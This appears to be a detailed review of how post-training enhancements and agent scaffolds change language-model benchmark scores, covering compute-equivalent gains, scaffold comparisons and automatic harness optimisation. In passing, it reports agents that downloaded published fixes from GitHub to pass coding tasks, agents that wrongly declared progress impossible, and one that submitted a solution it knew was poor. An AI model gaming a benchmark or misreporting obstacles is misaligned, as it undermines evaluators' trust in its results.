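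An enhancement's gain can vary with model size. Suppose a plain model scores 40 and an enhanced model scores 50 at the same training compute, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the plain model's score and 20 to the enhanced model's. The plain model needs ten times the compute to reach 50, so the CEG is 10. But cutting the enhanced model's compute by a factor of about 3.2 lowers its score to 40, so the gain is only 3.2 if it is defined as compute saved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in training methods, handles this by treating the gain as a function of compute and stating the amount of compute at which a given figure applies.

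An enhancement with a CEG of 5 also isn't necessarily as useful overall as five times the training compute, because more training tends to improve many skills at once, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 comes from asking people which answers they preferred, and the model was trained to produce answers people prefer.

Some recent scaffolds are narrow in a similar way. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models designed scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The strongest scaffolds worked largely by turning regularities in the benchmark tasks into explicit procedures, including ordinary code that solved part of the problem. A large gain from such a scaffold may not carry over to tasks without those regularities.

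The choice of benchmarks also biases the estimates upward, because researchers have reason to publish the tests on which their technique does well. They are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model if their smaller model outperforms it. Davidson and colleagues then usually kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark.

Newer results often lack the data for a proper estimate. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B completed 8.9% of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, when a scaffold ran it as agent, summariser and corrector. That was about twice its score without the scaffold, and more than the 7.1% scored by DeepSeek-Coder 33B Instruct. We can't infer a CEG of 4 from the larger model having about four times as many parameters, because the models come from different developers and training compute also depends on the amount of training text.

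Controlled experiments would avoid many of these problems. For changes to the training process, researchers can train small models with and without the change and compare how much compute each needs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes such a test with a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times and occasionally about 10 times. A typical gain of 5 to 30 times from a prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning looks high by comparison, which fits with the many reasons to think that the review's estimates are biased upward.

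The review's figures also come mostly from older models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-3.5. By the time of the review, training on instructions and human preferences had become standard. The launch score of a model trained this way already includes the benefit, so nobody can gain it again after release.

### Forecasting several enhancements together

Estimating how much a released model might improve requires knowing the combined effect of many enhancements. Multiplying their separate gains would probably give far too high a total, since two techniques may correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but found too few studies that tested enhancements both separately and in combination. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, different scaffolds corrected overlapping but not identical sets of errors, which fits that expectation. Combining them could therefore improve results,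 but by less than the sum of their separate gains.

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to forecast the total anyway, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI. In a disclaimer, they call the draft "context for upcoming experiments, not complete work" and warn of poorly justified guesswork. They first adjusted each CEG to represent an "average task", mostly downward. They then guessed how well each technique combines with earlier ones of the same kind, and raised its gain to an exponent between 0 and 1 to reflect this. For example, they put the combined gain from WebGPT's browser and a text-retrieval method at 9, and Toolformer's gain at 7. They gave Toolformer an exponent of 0.3 because its tools overlap with the browser, so the new total for tools was 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

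To combine the five kinds of enhancement, Lifland and colleagues sorted their totals from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M, which they call an arbitrary constant, to 0.6. Their latest totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000, whereas multiplying the totals would give about 860 million, so the result depends heavily on how much the gains are assumed to overlap.

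The total grew by about one order of magnitude (a factor of 10) a year. With other values of M that Lifland and colleagues consider defensible, it grew by 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or factors of about 4 to 40. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a "purported" factor of 3 a year from post-training enhancements, which is below this range.

Part of the apparent progress in the draft's trend would also disappear if inference compute were held fixed, because newer scaffolds often use more of it. Lifland and colleagues meant to count only enhancements that raise inference cost by up to 100 times, but their table lists about 160 times for LATS and 200 times for verification. On the other hand, they probably missed many useful techniques. They expected these effects to roughly cancel out but had no data to check this.

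Their trend also combines gains from different models, so a technique that works only on a new model adds to the trend without helping an old one. An old model may also reach a limit. Lifland and colleagues argue that no practical set of enhancements could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They conclude that the data are insufficient, that experiments should keep the base model fixed, and that future work should mostly forecast raw performance instead of CEG. Because the result depends so much on M, the draft is more useful as a list of what researchers would need to measure than as a forecast.

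### The gain from reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning model", a model trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates a CEG for this change. Epoch AI first fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's earlier models. It then used the curve to estimate how much training compute o1's score would require, and divided this by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on.

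On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was about 9. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, CEG estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, but this increase may be far more than the 1% typical of light fine-tuning.

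Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggests that training and longer thinking contribute about equally. A total compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 would then be the product of two factors of about 3. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking increased its token use by a further 10 to 20 times.

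Epoch AI stresses how uncertain these numbers are. OpenAI has not said which model o1 or its successor o3 is based on, and the Anthropic estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily checked answers, where this kind of training works best. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one that involves guessing where a photo was taken.

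A gain measured on the first reasoning models may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that on three of four measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Developers also began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning around the same time, so reasoning alone may not explain the change.

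### Trading training compute for inference compute

Many enhancements use extra inference compute instead of more training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several of these techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. As a rule of thumb, they expected each one to save about one order of magnitude of training compute and to increase inference compute by somewhat more than one order of magnitude.

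In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the rule of thumb on newer models. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best model in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. The best model in one group needed about 111,000 tokens, and the best in a group with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 25), but the two token counts differ by only about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 14). Either figure agrees with the rule. The groups contain different models from different dates, so better training methods may explain part of the difference.

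Tokens are also not the same as compute, because a smaller model needs less compute for each token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the two costs:

training compute ≈ 6 · N · D, inference compute ≈ 2 · N · k

In one comparison that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a version of the programming model AlphaCode with about 0.28 billion parameters drew a million samples per problem and beat a version with 8.7 billion parameters that drew 1,000. The large model had taken about 100 times as much training compute. The small model drew 1,000 times as many samples, but each took about 31 times less compute, so it used only about 33 times as much inference compute if the samples were equally long.

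The same formulas affect what counts as compute-optimal training. If users will draw many samples, every extra parameter adds to the compute needed for each one, so it is more efficient to train a smaller model on more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* consistently recommends such models. The plain model used as the baseline for a CEG should therefore depend on how people will use it, which the original definition doesn't take into account.

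Extra inference can replace only so much training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined. He also compared two models that OpenAI released on the same date, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a hard benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained at least as much on an easier agent benchmark. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also finds limits in a simplified mathematical model, where drawing more candidate answers beats more training only if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

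### Converting gains into years

A CEG can also be expressed as the time that developers take to increase training compute by the same factor. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then

years = log(CEG) / log(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a CEG of 5 equals one year of growth and a CEG of 20 equals about 1.9 years. The last column of the table also includes better software. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year for the same capability. Multiplying this by the fivefold growth in compute gives a factor of 30 a year.

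| CEG | Compute grows 4 times a year | 5 times a year | 6 times a year | Compute and software together, 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
| 5 | 1.2 years | 1.0 year | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 20 | 2.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

Uncertainty about compute growth changes the answer by only a few months. Whether the comparison includes better software matters much more. Enhancements with a CEG of 5 may let an old model match an unenhanced model trained with the same methods and the compute available a year later. But new models also benefit from better methods, so the enhancements make up for only about half a year of actual progress. The half-year figure is rough, because the estimate of software progress may already include some post-training enhancements.

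Training compute doesn't always increase from one model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A year of compute growth improves a model on many tasks, whereas most of the gains in the review apply to a few benchmarks.

The CEG itself is usually the largest source of uncertainty. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the original estimate of 9 for chain of thought is equivalent to about 1.4 years of growth, while the later estimates of 1.2 to 2 are equivalent to between six weeks and five months.

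## Experiments that compare scaffolds on the same model

Running one model in several scaffolds gives more direct evidence of a scaffold's effect than estimates of compute-equivalent gain. The results published since 2024 range from no detectable difference between scaffolds to a doubling of the score, but some of the experiments also changed things other than the scaffold.

### Developer training and outside scaffolding on GPT-4

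METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on their own, ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2024. Its example protocol for evaluating dangerous capabilities includes a safety margin for improvements that might arrive before the next test, and METR wanted a rough idea of how large those improvements could be.

It collected 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total weight. Every agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

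METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added tools for browsing, viewing images, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last stage, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. The finished agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks.

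The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, since each of the two scores had a margin of error of about 6 points. The scaffold may still have helped, because a symmetric confidence interval around a gain of 8 points that includes zero also includes a gain of 16. OpenAI's training had a much clearer effect, about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold.

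Some of METR's choices may have widened the measured differences. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one of their tasks. METR may also have underestimated the possible gains, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service and left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

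METR also ran two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library, on the same model. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, even though METR had added its own code to the LangChain agent to shorten long outputs and stop stuck commands. Testing a model with only a popular public scaffold may therefore give a lower score than testing it with a much simpler one.

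### Five models in three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a larger comparison, whose hypotheses and methods were registered before data collection. Five models each answered 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, planner-actor-rater, the model wrote a plan, carried it out with tools and checked its own answer, in three separate roles. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then followed it from a fresh prompt.

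A software fault ended some attempts with Anthropic's models, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. Those attempts count as wrong in the table's three columns of Level 2 scores. The last column is calculated from Starace's counts of correct and faulty attempts.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap, faults counted as wrong | Largest gap, faults left out | Gap between the two planning scaffolds, faults left out |
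|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 points | 26 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 points | 22 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 points | 28 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points | 4 points |

Starace's main result is that Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. That gap leaves out faulty attempts, which may overrate the planning scaffolds because the fault may have occurred more often on hard questions. Counting every faulty attempt as wrong halves the gap to 14 points, but this underrates the planning scaffolds.

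A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, whereas the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and an editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the loop, as Starace acknowledges. The planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in both. Much of its 28-point gain could come from the search tool, the written plan or both, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

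This also affects the study's most surprising conclusion, the rejection of Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With faulty attempts left out, the prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the largest gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions Opus had the largest gap, and a statistical model of all the results also went against the prediction. But the rejection depends on the comparisons with ReAct, because with equal tools Haiku is by far the most sensitive of the three and Opus the least. Gemini still scored 11 points higher with one planning scaffold than with the other, so a strong model can benefit from a change of loop alone.

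The planning scaffolds recovered more often from mid-run errors. Among Level 2 attempts in which at least one tool call failed, ReAct reached the right answer in 38%, planner-actor-rater in 57% and planner-then-executor in 51%, averaged over the five models. The planning scaffolds also used fewer tool calls, about 9 and 6 per attempt respectively, compared with 22 for ReAct. Starace suggests that a rater may catch an error, or that a written plan may remain usable after one failed step, but did not test either explanation. Browser errors may also be harder to recover from than search tool errors. The easier questions did not show the same pattern, and some combinations of model and scaffold had no failed tool calls.

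Planning didn't help everywhere. Starace expected planner-then-executor to do especially well on questions with attached documents. Only one of ten combinations of model and level supported this, and that result disappeared when the faulty attempts were excluded.

To limit costs, Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan. A separate planning step may help a model more when it isn't reasoning at length before it acts. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. Fifteen of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all of them with Anthropic's models.

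### Coding products and simple loops

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, their scaffolds for software engineering. In February 2026, METR tested whether these scaffolds raise a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally uses two general scaffolds of its own, a ReAct loop and Triframe. Before every action, Triframe has an adviser suggest a strategy, then generates several possible actions in parallel and carries out the highest-rated one.

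Neither Claude Code nor Codex did detectably better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

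METR read through runs in which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, and rescored some answers that the grading code had rejected because of a stray space or line break. It also noticed behavior better suited to a conversation than to an unattended test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted that solution anyway.

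METR warns that its adaptations of both products were still rough and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better with it. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that two scaffolds are equally good, and the test covered only one pair of scaffolds for each model.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested how much the scaffold affects results. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source product OpenCode and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. They also reran unchanged combinations of model and scaffold, because scores can vary by chance between runs. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

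Four of the models also attempted the remaining tasks, of which 445 could be scored. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, the difference was within 5 points, judged by its 90% confidence interval. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models differed by only 0.2 points.

A few combinations of scaffold and model did show real differences, and no scaffold was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The lower scores coincided with responses that hit the output length limit, which OpenCode did not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs.

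Liu and Han also found that web access can inflate a scaffold's score. When their agents had web access, 71% of early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. Without that precaution, a scaffold with better web tools could score higher because its agents find the published answer more often.

Scaffolds that solve similar numbers of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the share of tasks solved varied by 2 to 8 percentage points between three scaffolds on the same model, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest. The two took a similar number of turns, but OpenCode used far more tokens in each.

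### How one model scored both 33% and 62%

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in their own scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the model. Starace cites this as a gap of roughly 30 points on a single model, but the comparison wasn't controlled.

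The 33% comes from a deliberately simple agent with a command line, Python and a file editor. It made one attempt per task and stopped after 50 messages. The 62.2% is another team's leaderboard entry for Aide, a commercial coding assistant. Pimpale and colleagues explain that top scaffolds typically use more computation or more tools, and often include separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying.

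The exact model version may also differ. The *Aide* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, identifies the model only as "Sonnet 3.5". In the simple scaffold, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.1% and the June version scored 26.9%.

Anthropic reached 49% with the October version in its own minimal scaffold, which had a prompt, a command-line tool and an editing tool. About half of the gap is therefore between two simple scaffolds with similar tools. The limit of 50 messages may explain some of that difference, but the prompts and editing tools also differed.

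The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab then reached 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in CodeMonkeys, a system that writes many candidate repairs and tests for each bug and selects one repair to submit. The run cost about $2,300. At least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of the tasks, so better selection could have raised the score. The difference between 33% and 62.2% probably comes from a weak baseline, extra attempts and better selection. It shows what a determined team could get from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but doesn't isolate the effect of any one change to the scaffold.

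### A doubling on optimisation tasks

In a case study from June 2026, researchers roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on a task with no single right answer. The agent had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a judge, another copy of Opus 4.6, liked. The agent didn't know the judge's preferences and could have only a limited number of poems scored, so it had to decide what to try, learn from the results and know when to continue.

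One successful change was adding a few sentences to the prompt, which told the agent that the task was learnable, that a near-perfect prompt existed and that a score of around 4 was far from the best possible. The agent then used its scored poems more effectively. With 1,000 scored poems, the same information raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale.

Another scaffold used handoffs. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the scaffold shut it down and started a new one with the saved prompt, its predecessor's summary and all the earlier results. Frequent context compaction worked similarly. Agents with these scaffolds explored more and kept improving for longer.

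Demanding more work did not have this effect. When the scaffold told the agent to work harder after every submission, the agent later declared further progress impossible in 13 of 15 long runs, although it had used less than half of its allowance on average. When the scaffold told the agent that it had to use 95% of the allowance before finishing, the agent wasted many scored poems on prompts it had already tested. A more elaborate scaffold with a manager and several subordinate agents did not help either.

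The doubling is hard to generalise. The tasks all came from one family, with five hidden judges, and the researchers tried several methods on the same tasks. The most effective prompt also gave the agent true information about how good a solution could be, which someone facing a new problem wouldn't normally have. The comparisons fixed the number of scored poems but not total computation. At the largest allowance, agents with the improved prompt used about 1.3 times as many tokens, and at a smaller one, compaction or handoffs used a further 2.4 times as many.

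### Why the experiments disagree

How much a scaffold change helps depends heavily on the original scaffold. Dettmers (2026) describes small open models that solved no tasks in his coding agent because they misspelled function names when calling tools. Matching each name to the closest real function raised the share of tasks solved to 7%, and closing unfinished tool calls raised it to 14%. These changes recovered usable work that the original agent had discarded, but did not make the models better programmers. An agent that already handled such errors would have gained nothing.

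Many large differences between published scores may have similar causes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which one model's score changes by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. Liu and Han cite another comparison in which a single scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A low score can therefore result from a poor connection to the benchmark rather than a poorly designed scaffold.

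Chance also widens the apparent differences, especially in small studies that run each combination once. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Chance also affects counts of which tasks each scaffold solves. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 147 software issues with the best of five scaffolds and 184 with at least one of the five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed as ones a better scaffold could fix. But five runs with the best scaffold would probably also have solved more than 147 issues in total, so some of the 37 may have been solved because the model had more attempts.

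The type of task also matters. When an agent repairs a known bug, tests give it clear feedback, and current models already know to read the code, change it and run the tests. The poetry task rewarded persistence and careful experiments, which the agents didn't show by default. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of long AI research tasks, found that a scaffold that helps with one kind of work can hurt with another, even on the same model. With Claude Opus, average scores in Claude Code and OpenCode differed by at most 0.021 in three of four categories, but by 0.049 on programming graphics chips.

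Training can make a scaffold unnecessary, or tie a model to a particular one. METR's raw GPT-4 needed a worked demonstration to act as an agent, while later versions did not. Vibe Kanban, a maker of coding-agent software, reports that most agents based on Claude 4, including its own, don't beat Anthropic's baseline despite their special tools. It thinks this is partly because Anthropic trained Claude to use the command line, which can do most of what those tools do. This is the company's impression and not an experiment, though the company had no commercial reason to make it up. Liu and Han, however, cite evidence that models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

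People also put very different amounts of effort into tuning scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much smaller gap between basic and strong scaffolds on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, than on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect this is because fewer people had tried to raise Cybench scores. Tuning a scaffold for one purpose may not help at all with another. This could explain the METR result, since Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check in on the work. Automatic optimisation can tune a scaffold far more intensively than a person would, and Kim and colleagues note that very large gains have been reported for such methods.

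### Whether stronger models gain less

A scaffold that helps a model plan, use tools and check its work has less to add once developers have trained the model to do these things itself. Scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to fit this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, less than a percentage point below its score with a much richer one.

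Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026, agents in simple scaffolds would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87%. But Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 76.8% in the 100-line scaffold and 80.9% in its developer's own test. The gap between simple and strong scaffolds was therefore about 4 points, not the predicted 33. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, because the forecasters stopped their agent after 50 messages. Their forecast also didn't account for reasoning models.

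Scaffolds built by other AI models show a similar trend. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, all 72 scaffolding runs scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold, by an average of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger target models had less room for improvement, and a scaffold had to intervene more selectively to avoid spoiling answers that were already correct. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes the same idea as a curve in which a few basic tools bring large early gains and later work mostly improves safety and convenience. It presents this as an intuition, without measurements.

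Some of this narrowing occurs because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that solves 93% of a benchmark can't gain more than 7 points from any scaffold. In the tests by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of the tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of 2 points but about 30% fewer failures. The survey's ranges are also hard to compare across models because they cover more scaffolds for the older ones, and so are more likely to include a very good or very bad scaffold.

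The opposite view is that scaffolds remain valuable on tasks that are still hard. The best evidence comes from *Beyond the Model* (2026), which compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of different strengths. According to a summary in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), stronger models gained less from OpenCode, the fuller scaffold, when repairing reported bugs but more in open-ended work on a code repository. Open-ended work may require managing files, context and many dependent steps, and weak models may be unable to use the extra support.

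However, *Beyond the Model* ran its models with reasoning off, as Starace did. Both studies may therefore overstate how much a scaffold's planning helps a strong model that can reason for itself. A clearer test would run reasoning models on tasks that even the best of them often fail, with the same tools in every scaffold.

The computational limits that Gai and colleagues studied are a theoretical reason to expect some gains from scaffolds to persist as models improve. Even if a stronger model no longer needs a scaffold for one task, people can use that model as a component in a longer procedure.

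A stronger model may also need a different scaffold from its predecessor. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, moving to Claude Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, but only 6.1 in Claude Code. Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent had the highest score, 68.3%. The benchmark's developers suspect that rigid scaffolds hold capable models back. If so, removing parts of an old scaffold could raise a new model's score.

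## Whether better scaffolds add reliability or reach

People usually improve a scaffold by reading the logs of failed runs, guessing at a cause, changing the program and testing it again. In 2026, several research groups had AI models do all of this, which is called automatic harness optimisation. It has produced large gains without changing the model's weights. Researchers have rerun the old and new scaffolds dozens of times on the same tasks to test directly whether a better scaffold makes rare successes reliable or lets the model solve tasks it could not solve before.

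### How the search works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a simple version of the cycle. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, acts as the "proposer", and the model that attempts the tasks keeps its weights throughout. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer reads a folder with the source code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far.
2. It works out why runs failed and writes one or more new scaffolds.
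3. The system runs each new scaffold on a set of search tasks.
4. It saves the new code, scores and logs in the folder, and the next round begins.

A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In a test on text classification, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the proposer could read the logs, and 34.6% when it had only code and scores.

The final scaffold for text classification scored 48.6% on unseen cases, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by people, and put less than a quarter as much text into the context. For olympiad mathematics, the search found a better way of looking up similar solved problems. This raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points, though ordinary keyword search raised them by 3.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the new scaffold, compared with 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, one of the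 two scaffolds the search started from. That last gain is weak evidence because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They checked the new scaffold for task-specific text, but a scaffold can fit a set of tasks without mentioning them.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has each model revise its own scaffold, without a stronger model to propose the edits. The system sorts failed runs by cause, the model proposes several small edits, and the system tests each edit on two sets of tasks. The model sees logs from only one set. An edit is kept if it raises the score on at least one set and lowers it on neither.

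| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

Many of the surviving edits are mundane. MiniMax M2.5 often explored a task at length and stopped without writing the required answer file, so its new scaffold includes instructions to create that file early and to change course after 50 tool calls. Qwen3.5 received a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged.

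Scores on the second group of tasks help decide which edits are kept, so that group is not a true test set. An edit with no effect would still pass the rule roughly a quarter of the time, because each group's score would stay level or rise by chance about half the time. Such luck may explain part of the smaller gains, but not a 40-point rise over 180 AppWorld tasks. Zhang and colleagues also made only two attempts at each task, too few to distinguish tasks a model never solves from those it solves occasionally.

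### LawBench, case by case

This question rests on Kim and colleagues' distinction between elicitation and expansion. They used Meta-Harness with a newer proposer, Claude Opus 5, and compared the original scaffold with the one that did best on validation tasks. They repeated each task 64 or 128 times.

Their clearest results come from LawBench, in which a model reads a description of a case and predicts the criminal charges. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B attempted 100 test cases 64 times each. The original scaffold showed the model a random selection of solved cases. The optimised scaffold built a memory from the same pool of solved cases and looked up relevant material for each new case.

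| Attempts per case | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.86% | 44.00% | 25.14 points |
| 4 | 35.12% | 50.51% | 15.39 points |
| 8 | 42.15% | 52.59% | 10.44 points |
| 64 | 53.00% | 56.00% | 3.00 points |

The success rate of a single attempt more than doubled, but the number of cases solved at least once rose only from 53 to 56. With the original scaffold, a user would have needed more than eight attempts and a perfect verifier to match one attempt with the new scaffold.

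Kim and colleagues also report how much each group of cases contributed to the 25.14-point gain. The next table shows average success rates calculated from their figures.

| Cases solved at least once | Number | Average success rate before | Average success rate after | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both scaffolds | 49 | 37% | 80% | +21.02 points |
| Only with the optimised scaffold | 7 | 0% | 66% | +4.64 points |
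| Only with the original scaffold | 4 | 13% | 0% | −0.52 points |
| With neither | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

About 84% of the gain therefore came from cases the model could already solve some of the time. But success on those 49 cases was often not very rare to begin with, since the average success rate was already 37%.

The seven newly solved cases are harder to dismiss as luck. The model had failed each of them 64 times, then solved them two times in three on average. Its original success rate on some of them may have been slightly above zero, but a rise from 2% to 66% would be almost as useful as a rise from zero.

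The small increase in coverage is less certain. When Kim and colleagues built the new scaffold's memory once and reused it for all 64 attempts, instead of rebuilding it each time, the single-attempt score hardly changed, at 43.53%. But the number of cases solved at least once fell back to 53, the same as before the optimisation. Some of the coverage measured over many attempts seems to come from showing the model different examples on each attempt.

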